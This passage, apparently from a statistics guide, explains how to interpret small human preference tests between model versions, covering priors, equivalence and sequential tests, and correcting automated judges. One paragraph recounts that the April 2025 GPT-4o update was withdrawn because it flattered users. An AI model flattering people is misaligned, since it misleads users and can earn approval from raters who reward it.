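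The flat prior is less neutral than it may seem, because it assumes that a 95% win rate is as plausible as a 52% one, which is unrealistic for successive versions of one model. It also adds almost no information beyond the p-value, since the 13% chance that the new version is worse nearly equals the one-sided p-value from the mid-p test. "An 87% chance of being better" and "p = 0.32" therefore describe nearly the same evidence, though the percentage sounds far more impressive. A team that treated a 95% probability as proof would accept 31 wins in 50, for which p is 0.12.

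Records of past experiments are a better basis for a prior. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effects of product changes tested by online companies typically centre on zero, and shows this for three groups of experiments at Netflix. That supports a sceptical prior for routine updates. But a new model version may have had months of training aimed at what raters like, so its prior could reasonably be centred above 50%. The developer's own large comparisons of earlier versions would be the best guide. Win rates from announcements are less useful, because companies are more likely to publish favourable results.

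A Bayesian analysis can also seem to support equality. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, lists Bayes factors among the methods for testing whether there is any effect at all. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Exact equality predicted 29 wins about three times as well as the hypothesis that every win rate is equally likely, but only about as well as the sceptical Beta(50, 50). The factor of three isn't good evidence that the versions are equal, because it arises mainly from the first alternative spreading so much probability over extreme win rates that nobody expected.

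### What if the result had been significant?

Four more wins, for a total of 33, would have made the result significant, but a significant win in such a small study would be a large overestimate if the true win rate is 55%. The true margin over 50% would then be 5 points, and the study would have about an 8% chance of reaching significance. To reach it, the new version would need an observed margin of at least 16 points, more than three times the true one.

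Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, and the sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The results for 50 independent judgments are as follows.

| True win rate | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration of the margin | Significant results in the wrong direction |
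|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 8.9 times | 20% |
| 55% | 8% | 3.6 times | 3% |
| 60% | 24% | 1.9 times | 0.1% |
| 70% | 78% | 1.1 times | Almost none |

Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. The table fits this rule well. In small preference tests, exaggeration is the more common problem because sign errors are frequent only when the versions are almost equal.

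In their main example, a survey of nearly 3,000 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold on average, neither of which can be worked out from the p-value alone.

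The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If the team used its own 58%, the calculation would add no information beyond the data it already has. Gelman and Carlin also object to using the smallest difference that matters, because the true difference may well be smaller. For example, a developer might care only about win rates above 60% when its updates typically achieve 52%. A study designed to detect 60% would be far too small to detect a typical update.

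Lakens and colleagues disagree in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. They argue that researchers worried about trivially small effects should test against a minimum effect instead of against zero. The team would then test whether the true win rate exceeds 55%, and would need at least 34 wins in 50 for a significant result at a one-sided 5% level. To warn about exaggeration, they prefer to report the critical effect size, here 66%. In the blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) goes further and calls sign errors conceptually incoherent, because their probability is the same as error rates that statisticians already use.

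Gelman replied in the same post that these calculations are for understanding what happens when people select results by significance. He seldom selects results that way, so he seldom needs the calculations in his own work, but he recommends them to others. For a team with 50 judgments, the critical effect size is probably the better figure to publish, because it doesn't require a guess about the true win rate. The exaggeration ratio is more useful before the study, when it can show a team that even a significant result would estimate the improvement poorly.

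The 29-win result was not selected for being significant, so its 58% is not inflated in the same way. But if the developer included only significant comparisons in its release history, omitting this result would help inflate the average reported improvement.

### Why observed power does not help

A team that gets p = 0.32 may try to explain the result by calculating the study's power at the win rate it observed. If the true win rate were 58%, a study with 50 judgments would have about 16% power, so the team might argue that the result was not significant only because the study was too small.

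The 16% is correct as a description of the design. It can't explain the result, because Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that power calculated from the observed effect depends entirely on the p-value. For a standard two-sided test with z as the test statistic, it is

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. A p-value of 0.05 always converts to an observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.32 to about 17%. Nearly every non-significant result therefore comes with low observed power, whether or not the versions differ. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends using observed effects to estimate the power of a set of studies, but accepts that the calculation is inappropriate for a single test.

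Observed power can make evidence of a difference look like evidence of equality. Some researchers reason that if a powerful test finds no significant difference, the null hypothesis is probably true. Suppose the new version wins 32 of 50 comparisons in one study and 26 of 50 in another. Neither result is significant, but observed power is about 45% in the first study and 4% in the second. By that reasoning, 32 wins to 18 would wrongly count as better evidence of equality than 26 to 24, which is closer to an even split.

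Hoenig and Heisey find the same flaw in using a design's power to rule out win rates after a non-significant result. A team whose design had almost 80% power to detect a win rate of 70% can't conclude from the non-significant result that the true rate is lower, because 70% lies inside the confidence interval. Power is useful for planning a study, but once the data are in, the interval shows which win rates remain plausible.

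### Testing whether the new version is no worse

If the new version costs half as much to run, the team may only need to show that users won't find it noticeably worse. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on comparing prediction models, recommends a non-inferiority test for this situation. The team chooses in advance a margin for how much worse the new version can be, and the null hypothesis becomes that it is worse by more than that margin.

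If the team will accept a true win rate as low as 45%, it checks whether the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is above 45%. This bound is the lower end of a two-sided 90% confidence interval.

| Treatment of the 50 judgments | Lower bound | Above 45%? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46% | Yes |
| Five raters, correlation of 0.1 | 37% | No |
| Five raters with 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4 wins | 40% | No |

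If the judgments are independent, 29 wins are enough to show that the new version is not much worse, but not that it is better. The new version passes this test narrowly, as the bound would drop to 44% with 28 wins. It clearly fails the test once the team accounts for the judgments coming from five raters.

The team has to set the 45% threshold, like any threshold, before it sees the data. It should base the threshold on how much preference it would give up for the lower cost.

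Establishing non-inferiority can take far fewer judgments than establishing improvement. If the true win rate is 55%, a team needs about 155 independent judgments for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 45%, compared with 785 for showing that it differs from 50%. If the versions are really equal, the non-inferiority test needs about 620.

### Testing whether the versions are practically equal

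An equivalence test sets a limit on both sides. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the true win rate is above 45% and the other to show that it is below 55%. The team can claim equivalence only if both succeed, which happens when the 90% interval lies entirely within the limits. For 29 wins in 50, that interval runs from 46% to 69%, so the team cannot claim equivalence.

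In an equivalence test, 50 judgments could not have shown that the two versions are within 5 points of an even split, because even a 25–25 result gives a 90% interval from 39% to 61%. If the versions are truly equal, the team would need about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of showing this. Showing that two versions are practically equal takes at least as many judgments as showing that they differ by the same margin.

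Developers often skip this work. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh writes that "detection is not certification", meaning that failing to detect a difference doesn't certify that the models are equivalent.

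Singh also tabulates sample sizes for equivalence tests, but these sizes are too small. They are meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but they give only about 60%. With no true difference, the test can fail on either side, so the 20% chance of failure has to be split between the two sides, and the formula needs 1.28 where Singh uses the usual 0.84. A team using the tables would need to add nearly 40% to each figure.

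Even a successful equivalence test would not show that the versions are interchangeable. Singh compared accuracy scores from 1,707 pairings of an original model and a compressed one on the same benchmark. The two scores were identical in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Similarly, a 50% win rate could mean that two versions write almost identical answers, or that one is much better at explaining maths and the other at writing emails, which would matter a lot to a user who mostly wants help with maths.

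Ties also affect what an equivalence test measures. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a hidden watermark for AI-written text, asked people to compare watermarked and ordinary answers. The difference in preference was not significant (p = 0.54), and the paper then ran an equivalence test that counted ties, with a margin of 5%. In English, three annotators voted on each of 2,000 pairs. The majority preferred the watermarked answer in 124 pairs and the ordinary one in 146, and rated the two equally good in 1,482. With ties counted, the net preference against the watermark is 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from roughly 2.5 points against it to 0.3 points in its favour. Among the 270 pairs where the majority preferred one answer, the watermark's win rate is 46%, with an interval from 41% to 51%, which would fail a test with limits of 45% and 55%.

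Counting ties makes sense for a watermark, because its designers don't want people to notice it. A team choosing between versions could also count them, since users who see no difference lose nothing from a switch. But a margin of 5 points in net preference is a different standard from 5 points in win rate, so the team has to specify which it means.

A team that didn't set a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin its data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, reports this figure to avoid choosing a margin itself. In the running example, the upper end of the 90% interval is 69%, so the smallest margin the data support is 19 points either side of an even split, which few readers would call equivalence.

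### Why statisticians would answer differently

Much of the disagreement about results like this one comes from people wanting different things from a statistical method.

The case for strict testing is that developers make many comparisons and have an interest in the outcome. A developer who announced an improvement whenever the new version was ahead after 50 judgments would announce one for about 44% of versions that were no better than the old one. Requiring 33 wins reduces this to under 2%, and nobody has to trust the developer's judgment about priors. The rule also makes it harder to keep adjusting a model until a comparison comes out well, provided the developer counts every attempt. However, it would miss more than 90% of versions with a true win rate of 55%.

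People who prefer estimation object that the cutoff discards information. A result of 32 wins is almost the same as one of 33, and the intervals make this obvious. Hoenig and Heisey suspect that researchers who don't fully understand either method will do less harm with confidence intervals than with p-values. An interval is also useful to readers with different thresholds, since one may need a 52% win rate and another 60%. But it doesn't provide a rule for deciding what to do, and in practice many readers just check whether it includes 50%, which turns it back into a significance test.

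Bayesian inference gives the probability of a hypothesis directly, which is what people usually want to know. *LearnLM* used it for this reason to compare AI tutors, with hierarchical models to account for experts who judged each system repeatedly. A prior can also prevent overreaction to a lucky result. With the sceptical prior, 33 wins in 50 would give an estimated win rate of only 55%. But with so few judgments the prior has a large influence, and a developer could choose one that favours its own product.

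All of these methods treat 29 wins in 50 as weak evidence in favour of the new version. They differ more in which next step they support, and the team also needs to consider the downsides of each option when choosing one.

### Shipping the new version without claiming progress

Decision analysis starts from the consequences of each choice. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, applied it to website changes at eBay. If the company ships a change, it gains or loses the true effect on revenue; otherwise revenue stays the same. The best policy is then to ship whenever the expected effect, given the data and the prior, is positive.

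Using eBay's experiments from 2016, they calculated that in a typical case the company should ship when the one-sided p-value was below about 0.45, instead of the usual 0.05. When past effects average zero and follow a normal curve, the best threshold is 0.5, so the company should ship anything that comes out ahead. Sudijono and colleagues prove that in this framework there is always some p-value threshold that leads to the best decisions, so a company can keep its existing tests and change only the threshold.

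The same reasoning favours shipping after 29 wins in 50 if switching is free. *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025) recommends using *expected loss* for business decisions, which is the chance that a choice is wrong weighted by how wrong it would be. Shipping the new version could still be a mistake, but with the sceptical prior its expected loss is about 0.6 points of win rate, compared with about 3.3 points for keeping the old one.

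Switching usually has some drawbacks, however. Engineers have to deploy the new version, customers may have to adjust their prompts, and some users will miss the old one. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) tested several decision rules in simulations where 70% of changes had no effect. The rule based on expected loss did best when there was no penalty for shipping a useless change. A more cautious rule did better once the penalty reached about 2% of the average size of a real effect.

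The number of wins that would justify shipping the new version depends on the team's prior and on the cost of switching. If the value of switching rises in proportion to the true win rate, the team should ship when its estimate of that rate, based on both the prior and the data, exceeds the break-even rate.

| Prior | Wins needed in 50 if switching is free | Wins needed if the break-even rate is 55% |
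|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 26 | 28 |
| Sceptical, Beta(50, 50) | 26 | 33 |
| Optimistic, Beta(55, 45) | 21 | 28 |

With 29 wins, only a sceptical team with a break-even rate of 55% would keep the old version. It would need 33 wins to ship the new one, which is coincidentally also the number needed for significance. At a break-even rate of 50%, the optimistic team would ship even if the new version lost 29 to 21, because the team's confidence in its past releases outweighs the evidence from 50 judgments. These figures assume independent judgments. With five raters and a correlation of 0.1, the sceptical team would need 38 wins to ship at a break-even rate of 55%.

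The calculation covers only what the raters judged. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well with a small group of users, but OpenAI had to withdraw it because it flattered people. A positive expected win rate is a reason to ship only if separate checks find no serious problem that raters would overlook or even reward. A team should also be more willing to ship on weak evidence if it can quickly go back to the old version.

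A public claim of progress needs stronger evidence than the decision to ship. The developer bears much of the harm from a bad release and can often reverse the release, so it may reasonably act on its own prior. Customers and researchers don't share that prior, and may buy the product or build on the claim. They can reasonably ask for evidence that would persuade someone who started out sceptical. After 29 wins in 50, a sceptic would still see about a one-in-four chance that the new version is worse. The team can release the new version because it is probably better, and report that raters chose it in 29 of 50 judgments, without claiming that the test showed an improvement.

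## Gathering more evidence after an inconclusive result

A team whose new version wins 29 of 50 comparisons can ship it on weak evidence or gather more. The team could collect more human judgments, choose prompts that separate the versions more clearly, or add an automated judge and use the human judgments to correct its verdicts.

### Why the team can't test until it wins

Adding judgments and retesting until the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a team collects another 50 judgments, tests all 100, and continues in this way. Even if the versions are equally good, the win rate drifts up and down as judgments come in, so each test is another chance to find it high enough to be significant. If the team stops at that point, it won't see the win rate fall back.

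Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeated testing as data accumulate produces a false positive when two treatments are equally effective. One test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, two equally spaced tests 8%, five tests 14% and ten tests 19%. With enough tests, a false positive becomes almost certain. Testing after every observation is the worst practical case. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, found that doing so for up to 150 observations, with a true rate of 50%, gives a false positive 26.1% of the time.

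The extra judgments should also come from new raters, since more from the same five would add little.

### A fresh sample or planned looks

The simplest remedy is to treat the first 50 judgments as a pilot and collect a new sample of a size fixed in advance (785 judgments to detect a true win rate of 55%). Only the new judgments are tested, and only once. This test has a 5% false-positive rate regardless of the pilot's result.

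Testing a fresh sample works only if the team doesn't keep repeating it. Five fresh samples, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, which is worse than testing one growing sample five times. The team should therefore report the inconclusive first study alongside the second.

A team that wants to check results along the way can use a stricter threshold, provided it fixes the number of looks before it starts. Pocock's version applies the same threshold every time: p < 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five and 0.0106 for ten. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe two alternatives. With five looks, the Peto method requires p < 0.001 at the first four and p < 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts out extremely strict and relaxes to about p < 0.04. For a comparison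 with looks after every 50 judgments, the thresholds translate into these numbers of wins:

| Judgments so far | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| 100 | 63 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 90 | 96 | 92 |
| 200 | 118 | 124 | 117 |
| 250 | 145 | 141 | 142 |

A single test after 250 judgments would require 141 wins, so the Peto and O'Brien–Fleming methods add almost nothing to the number of wins needed at the end. In one set of simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one O'Brien–Fleming look raised the maximum sample size from 500 to between 502 and 519.

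Sticking to the plan can be frustrating. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. A single test would have given p < 0.05, but a plan with five looks at the data required p < 0.0158, so Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

A team can also use planned looks to stop a study that has little chance of success. Suppose the team plans 785 judgments, and after 400 judgments each version has 200 wins. Even if the true win rate is 55%, the chance of a significant result at the end is only about 20%. Ciolino and colleagues note that stopping for this reason doesn't increase false positives, though it does reduce power.

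### Stopping when one version is far enough ahead

*Simple Sequential A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) describes a rule that lets the team check after every judgment. The team chooses a maximum number of judgments, N, and tracks one version's wins minus its losses. If either version leads by 2.25√N, it wins. If the team reaches N judgments first, it stops without a winner. The O'Brien–Fleming column above follows nearly the same rule, since it requires a lead of 34 at every look.

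With N = 50, the required lead is 16, and the new version led by only 8. The team can't extend the study past N under this rule, so it has to start a new count. To detect a true win rate of 55% with about 80% power, it could set N at 830 and stop at a lead of 65. Every decisive judgment is a win for one of the versions, so the study avoids the inefficiency Miller warns of for web pages with high conversion rates, where the rule ignores visitors who don't convert.

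Some newer tests have no maximum number of judgments. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes a tenth of their money on the new version before each judgment, at even odds. Each win multiplies the money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. If the versions are equal, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. If a second bettor does the same for the old version, the chance that either reaches $40 is at most 5%, no matter when the team stops.

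After 29 wins and 21 losses, the first bettor has $1.74. If the team fixed the stake before the first judgment, it can keep those 50 judgments and collect more.

| Plan | Average judgments if the true rate is 60% | If it is 55% | If the versions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test after 785 judgments | 785 | 785 | 785 |
| Stop at a lead of 65, or after 830 judgments | 325 | 600 | 820 |
| Bet until one side has $40 | 250 | 750 | Usually never ends |

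The betting test depends on a good choice of stake. Betting a tenth of the current money each time is ideal if the true win rate is 55%, but if the rate is between 50% and 52.5%, the bettor will tend to lose money even though the new version is better. Kotawala used a test that spreads its bets over many possible differences, so no single stake has to be chosen. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, it needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test. The lead rule is probably the better choice for most teams, unless they can't say when they will stop.

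All of these calculations assume independent judgments. If new raters each give ten judgments and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the lead rule requires a maximum of about 1,580 judgments and a lead of about 124. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the improvement. A lead of 65 after 305 judgments is a 61% win rate, but the team stopped then because the lead was unusually large.

### Choosing prompts on which the versions differ

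Judgments are often wasted on prompts that both versions answer equally well. Suppose a fifth of users' requests are about maths, the new version wins 75% of judgments on those, and the versions are equal on everything else. The overall win rate is then 55%, which takes 785 judgments to detect. An evaluation using only maths prompts would need about 32.

However, the 75% applies only to maths. If the new version were slightly worse on other requests, winning 43% of those judgments, its overall win rate would be about 49%, and the maths test would not detect this. Lee's warning about curated prompts applies here too.

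*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Cohere, was an early attempt to automate the choice of prompts. The researchers had two models answer every prompt and compared the probabilities each model gave to the words in its own answer. They ranked the prompts by how much these probabilities differed, so that raters could judge the pairs of answers with the largest differences first.

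The benefit varied widely between pairs of models. Among the top 20% of prompts, the better of their two measures produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection when they compared two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and 22% fewer when they compared two sizes of Dolly. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, one measure reduced ties by about 10% and the other slightly increased them. They argue that the method is most useful for models from the same family, which are the ones developers usually compare. But they tested only four pairs of models, all small by current standards.

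Reducing ties also saves fewer comparisons than a larger margin between the versions would. If 40% of comparisons end in a tie, cutting ties by 54% would reduce the comparisons needed for 785 decisive judgments from about 1,300 to about 960, assuming the win rate stayed the same. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may over-represent some kinds of prompt, and they intended it for deciding which prompts to judge first, not which to exclude.

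A team that oversamples some kinds of prompt can correct for it by weighting the judgments. If half the judgments are on maths but only a fifth of real requests are, each maths judgment gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each of the others gets 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, build such weights into a betting test. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and human raters judge those more often. Poor predictions can slow the test but don't increase its false-positive rate. The method ranked groups of models using 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

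The saving would be far smaller for two close versions. When judgments split almost evenly, their formula implies that ideal prompt selection makes evidence accumulate faster by a factor of about 1 + 4v, where v is the variance of the true win rate across prompts. In the maths example v is 0.01, so the gain is only 4%. Even if v were 0.05, the team would need only about a sixth fewer judgments. The reported saving is larger because ranking many models also allows the method to skip many pairs and quickly settle those with a clear winner.

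A much smaller evaluation therefore requires a narrower claim. A developer that wants to announce better maths help can reasonably test only maths prompts, but it has to choose that category beforehand, rather than because the new version's 29 wins happened to be concentrated there.

### Why an automated judge needs correcting

A language model can compare the two versions on thousands of prompts at little cost. But if its verdicts are biased towards long answers and the new version writes longer ones, they will show an improvement that people don't see. Collecting more verdicts makes the result look more certain but doesn't remove the bias.

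Researchers often check an automated judge against a few human ratings and, if the two agree well, analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. In simulations, Arawjo found that this can produce many false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small, consistent bias can produce a statistically significant difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but even with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests gave a false positive.

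Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores agreed well with human ratings (kappa = 0.66), but they differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), whereas the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

### Prediction-powered inference step by step

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to estimate and remove an automated judge's bias. Suppose the team randomly picks 50 prompts from a pool of 1,000 for its human raters, who again choose the new version 29 times. The automated judge then compares the versions on all 1,000 prompts.

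1. The team averages the judge's verdicts over all 1,000 prompts. The judge chose the new version on 640, or 64%.
2. On the 50 prompts with human ratings, the judge chose the new version 33 times and people chose it 29 times. The average human-minus-judge difference is −4/50, or −8 percentage points.
3. The team adds this difference to the judge's average, which gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

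The precision depends on how often people and the judge disagree about individual prompts. If they disagree on ten of the 50, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's ratings more weight the better they predict human ratings. Here it gives an estimate of 57%, with a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval from 46% to 68%, so the result is still inconclusive.

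The value of the judge can be expressed as an effective number of human ratings:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human ratings, N is the number of items the judge scored, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge scores. This ρ is not the intraclass correlation. In the example ρ² is about 0.34, so the 50 human judgments combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 74 human judgments alone.

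In the essay study, ρ² was 0.42, which gave 30 human ratings per topic an effective sample size of 47. The corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each time with a different random set of human-rated essays, and the corrected test found a significant difference in only 5% of the repetitions.

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends an automated judge if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each human rating worth about one and a half ratings without the judge. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the effort. Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human ratings for each version, and the accompanying software doesn't apply the correction with fewer than 15. The software doesn't yet handle win rates, but a win rate is an average of ones and zeros, so the basic calculation still works.

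The correction relies on the human-rated items having been chosen at random. If the team wrote its original 50 prompts by hand and added the other 950 later, it needs new human ratings on a random sample of all 1,000. It also has to adjust the judge's instructions on separate data, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. If only five people supply the ratings, the corrected result will still reflect their tastes.

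### How many human ratings are still necessary

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an equivalent formula to plan studies. In one example, ρ² is 0.7 and a study with only human ratings would need 200 of them. If the study also has 2,000 automated ratings, 65 human ratings are enough, or 100 if it has only 400 automated ratings.

However many items the judge scores, a team still needs at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of human ratings. A team that would otherwise need 785 ratings therefore needs at least about 785 × (1 − ρ²).

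| ρ² | Human judgments needed with 10,000 automated ones | With unlimited automated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 712 | 707 |
| 0.2 | 638 | 628 |
| 0.4 | 486 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 330 | 314 |
| 0.8 | 168 | 157 |

Kim also suggests collecting more human ratings for the categories of item on which the judge is less reliable. In an example with two equally large categories, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, the best allocation needs 94 human ratings. By the same formula, treating both categories alike would need about 101, so the best allocation saves only about seven ratings.

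The team has to estimate ρ² before it can work out how many ratings to collect, and a pilot may overestimate ρ². In the worked example, 50 prompts gave an estimate of 0.34, but the true value could plausibly be between about 0.14 and 0.55. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low figure.

For preferences between similar versions, ρ² may well be too low. If each version wins about half the time and there are no ties, a ρ² of 0.4 requires the judge and a human rater to agree on about 82% of prompts, and even 0.2 requires about 72%. The 66% agreement between GDPval's automatic grader and human experts corresponds to a ρ² of only about 0.1. With a judge that weak, adding 10,000 automated judgments to 50 human ones would help about as much as collecting six more human judgments.

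## Combining results across criteria and successive versions

A team that can't collect more judgments may already have other evidence. Raters often mark each pair of answers on several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, and the team may have compared earlier versions in the same way. Results that are inconclusive separately can look convincing together, but whether they justify a conclusion depends on how much their information overlaps and on what the team wants to claim.

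### Twenty of 25 criteria favour the new version

Suppose raters judge 25 criteria in one study, and the new version scores higher on 20 of them. If the criteria were independent, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.004, because a fair coin gives 20 or more heads in 25 tosses only 0.2% of the time.

But the same raters judged the same answers on every criterion. A rater who likes an answer tends to score it higher on everything, and a lucky draw of prompts helps the new version on all the criteria. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a program used a rater's verdicts on six criteria to predict which speech system the rater preferred overall, and it was right 86% of the time in languages left out of its training. One would expect this if the six criteria largely reflected a single impression, though it doesn't measure how closely they correlate.

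If the estimates for any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the sign test is badly wrong. Half the variance of each estimate is then luck that all the criteria share, and half is luck specific to that criterion. If the versions are really equal, the estimate for criterion j is, after rescaling,

F + Eⱼ

where F is the shared luck, Eⱼ is the specific luck, and both follow a standard normal curve. The criterion favours the new version when F + Eⱼ is above zero. For a given F, this happens with probability Φ(F), the share of the normal curve below F. Since F was itself drawn from that curve, Φ(F) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

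The study therefore works like 25 tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random, so every total from 0 to 25 is equally likely. Six of those 26 totals are 20 or more, so a total this high occurs 6/26, or 23%, of the time when there is no true difference. The two-sided p-value is 0.46. Even with a correlation of 0.2, 20 or more criteria would favour the new version about 9% of the time.

A permutation test does not require guessing the correlation among the criteria. For each judgment, the team randomly either swaps the version labels on all 25 criteria or leaves them all unchanged. It repeats this many times and counts how often at least 20 criteria favour the same version. If a few raters supplied all the judgments, the team should swap the labels on all of a rater's judgments together. With five raters, this allows only 32 combinations.

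### What a team can claim about its criteria

The team may want to know which criteria improved, but testing each one separately makes false positives likely. Drug trials that measure several outcomes have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates the chance that an ineffective drug will appear to help on at least one outcome when each is tested at the usual level. That chance is about 7% with three independent outcomes and 22% with ten. The same calculation gives 47% with 25, though a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes would reduce that to about 23%.

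Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the criteria are correlated. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The criteria before that point count as significant. The correction requires stronger evidence. With 50 judgments, the criterion with the smallest p-value needs 37 wins instead of 33. Detecting a true win rate of 55% on one criterion at the strictest threshold takes about 1,550 judgments instead of 785.

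A team can avoid correcting for multiple comparisons by averaging the criteria into a composite, with weights chosen in advance, and running one test on it. According to an FDA summary, a single test of a composite creates no multiplicity problem, but its components should be examined carefully. Averaging also removes some noise. If the correlation between criteria is 0.5, the average of 25 criteria has 52% of the variance of one criterion, so detecting an average win rate of 55% would take about 410 comparisons. However, a significant composite supports only a claim about the average, and a gain in tone could hide a loss of accuracy. If both matter, the team can require a significant result on each. This needs no correction, because a lucky result on one criterion isn't enough, but it makes a real improvement easier to miss.

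Hierarchical models estimate the results for all the criteria together and pull each estimate towards the average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, prefer this to corrections, which leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals. Their example is a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Separate tests found a significant effect at seven sites. A Bonferroni correction, which applies Holm's strictest threshold to every test, reduced this to five. They object that the correction discards real effects to guard against false positives when the true effect is exactly zero, which they rarely believe it is.

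How far the statistical model pulls each criterion's estimate toward the average depends on how much of the variation between criteria is noise. Suppose each criterion's win rate has a standard error of 7 points, half of that variance is shared across criteria, and the true win rates differ between criteria with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance specific to each criterion is then 24.5 from noise and 9 from real differences, so the estimate keeps 9/33.5, or 27%, of the criterion's distance from the average. If the average is 58%, a criterion with a win rate of 70% gets an estimate of about 61%.

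The statistical model has to account for the chance error that the 25 estimates share. If it treated their errors as independent, it would give the average a standard error of 1.4 points instead of about 5. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) warns that these models are "not immune" to multiplicity and proposes a way to check whether a particular model controls false positives.

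| Method | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holm's correction | These named criteria improved | Misses many real improvements |
| Composite chosen in advance | The weighted average improved | Can hide a decline |
| Hierarchical model | A likely range for each criterion | Depends on the model's assumptions |

For most small studies, a composite score seems the best choice, with the separate criteria reported descriptively. A rater's overall preference is also a composite, though each rater chooses how to weight the criteria.

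### Three steps of 29 wins in 50

Results from successive versions are more independent than results from different criteria, provided that each comparison uses new judgments. Several small gains can therefore be significant together even if none is significant alone. Suppose a developer's last three updates each won 29 of 50 judgments against the version before. Each result alone has p = 0.32. Pooled, they give 87 wins in 150, with an exact p-value of about 0.06 and a 95% interval from 50% to 66%. A fourth update with the same result would bring the total to 116 in 200, with p = 0.03.

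The pooled test assesses the average change per update. Wins of 37, 29 and 21 also add up to 87, but then the latest version lost to its predecessor. The developer could test whether the updates differ in their effect, but with 50 judgments each, this test detects only large differences. It gives p = 0.005 for 37, 29 and 21 wins, and p = 0.27 for 33, 29 and 25. To claim that every update was an improvement, the developer needs a significant result for each one.

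Pooling can also exaggerate the evidence if only a few people supply the judgments, especially if the same people judge every step. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 150 judgments from 15 raters provide about as much information as 79 independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.17. If the same five raters judged all three steps and kept the same leanings throughout, the 150 judgments are equivalent to only about 38 independent ones, and the p-value is about 0.37. The pool must also include every comparison the developer ran, even any that the new version lost.

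### A significant step beside a non-significant one

Suppose one update won 33 of 50 judgments (p = 0.03) and the next won 29 of 50 (p = 0.32). The win rates differ by 8 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points, so two equally good updates could easily have produced it (p = 0.41). The results therefore don't show that only the first update worked, or that progress is slowing.

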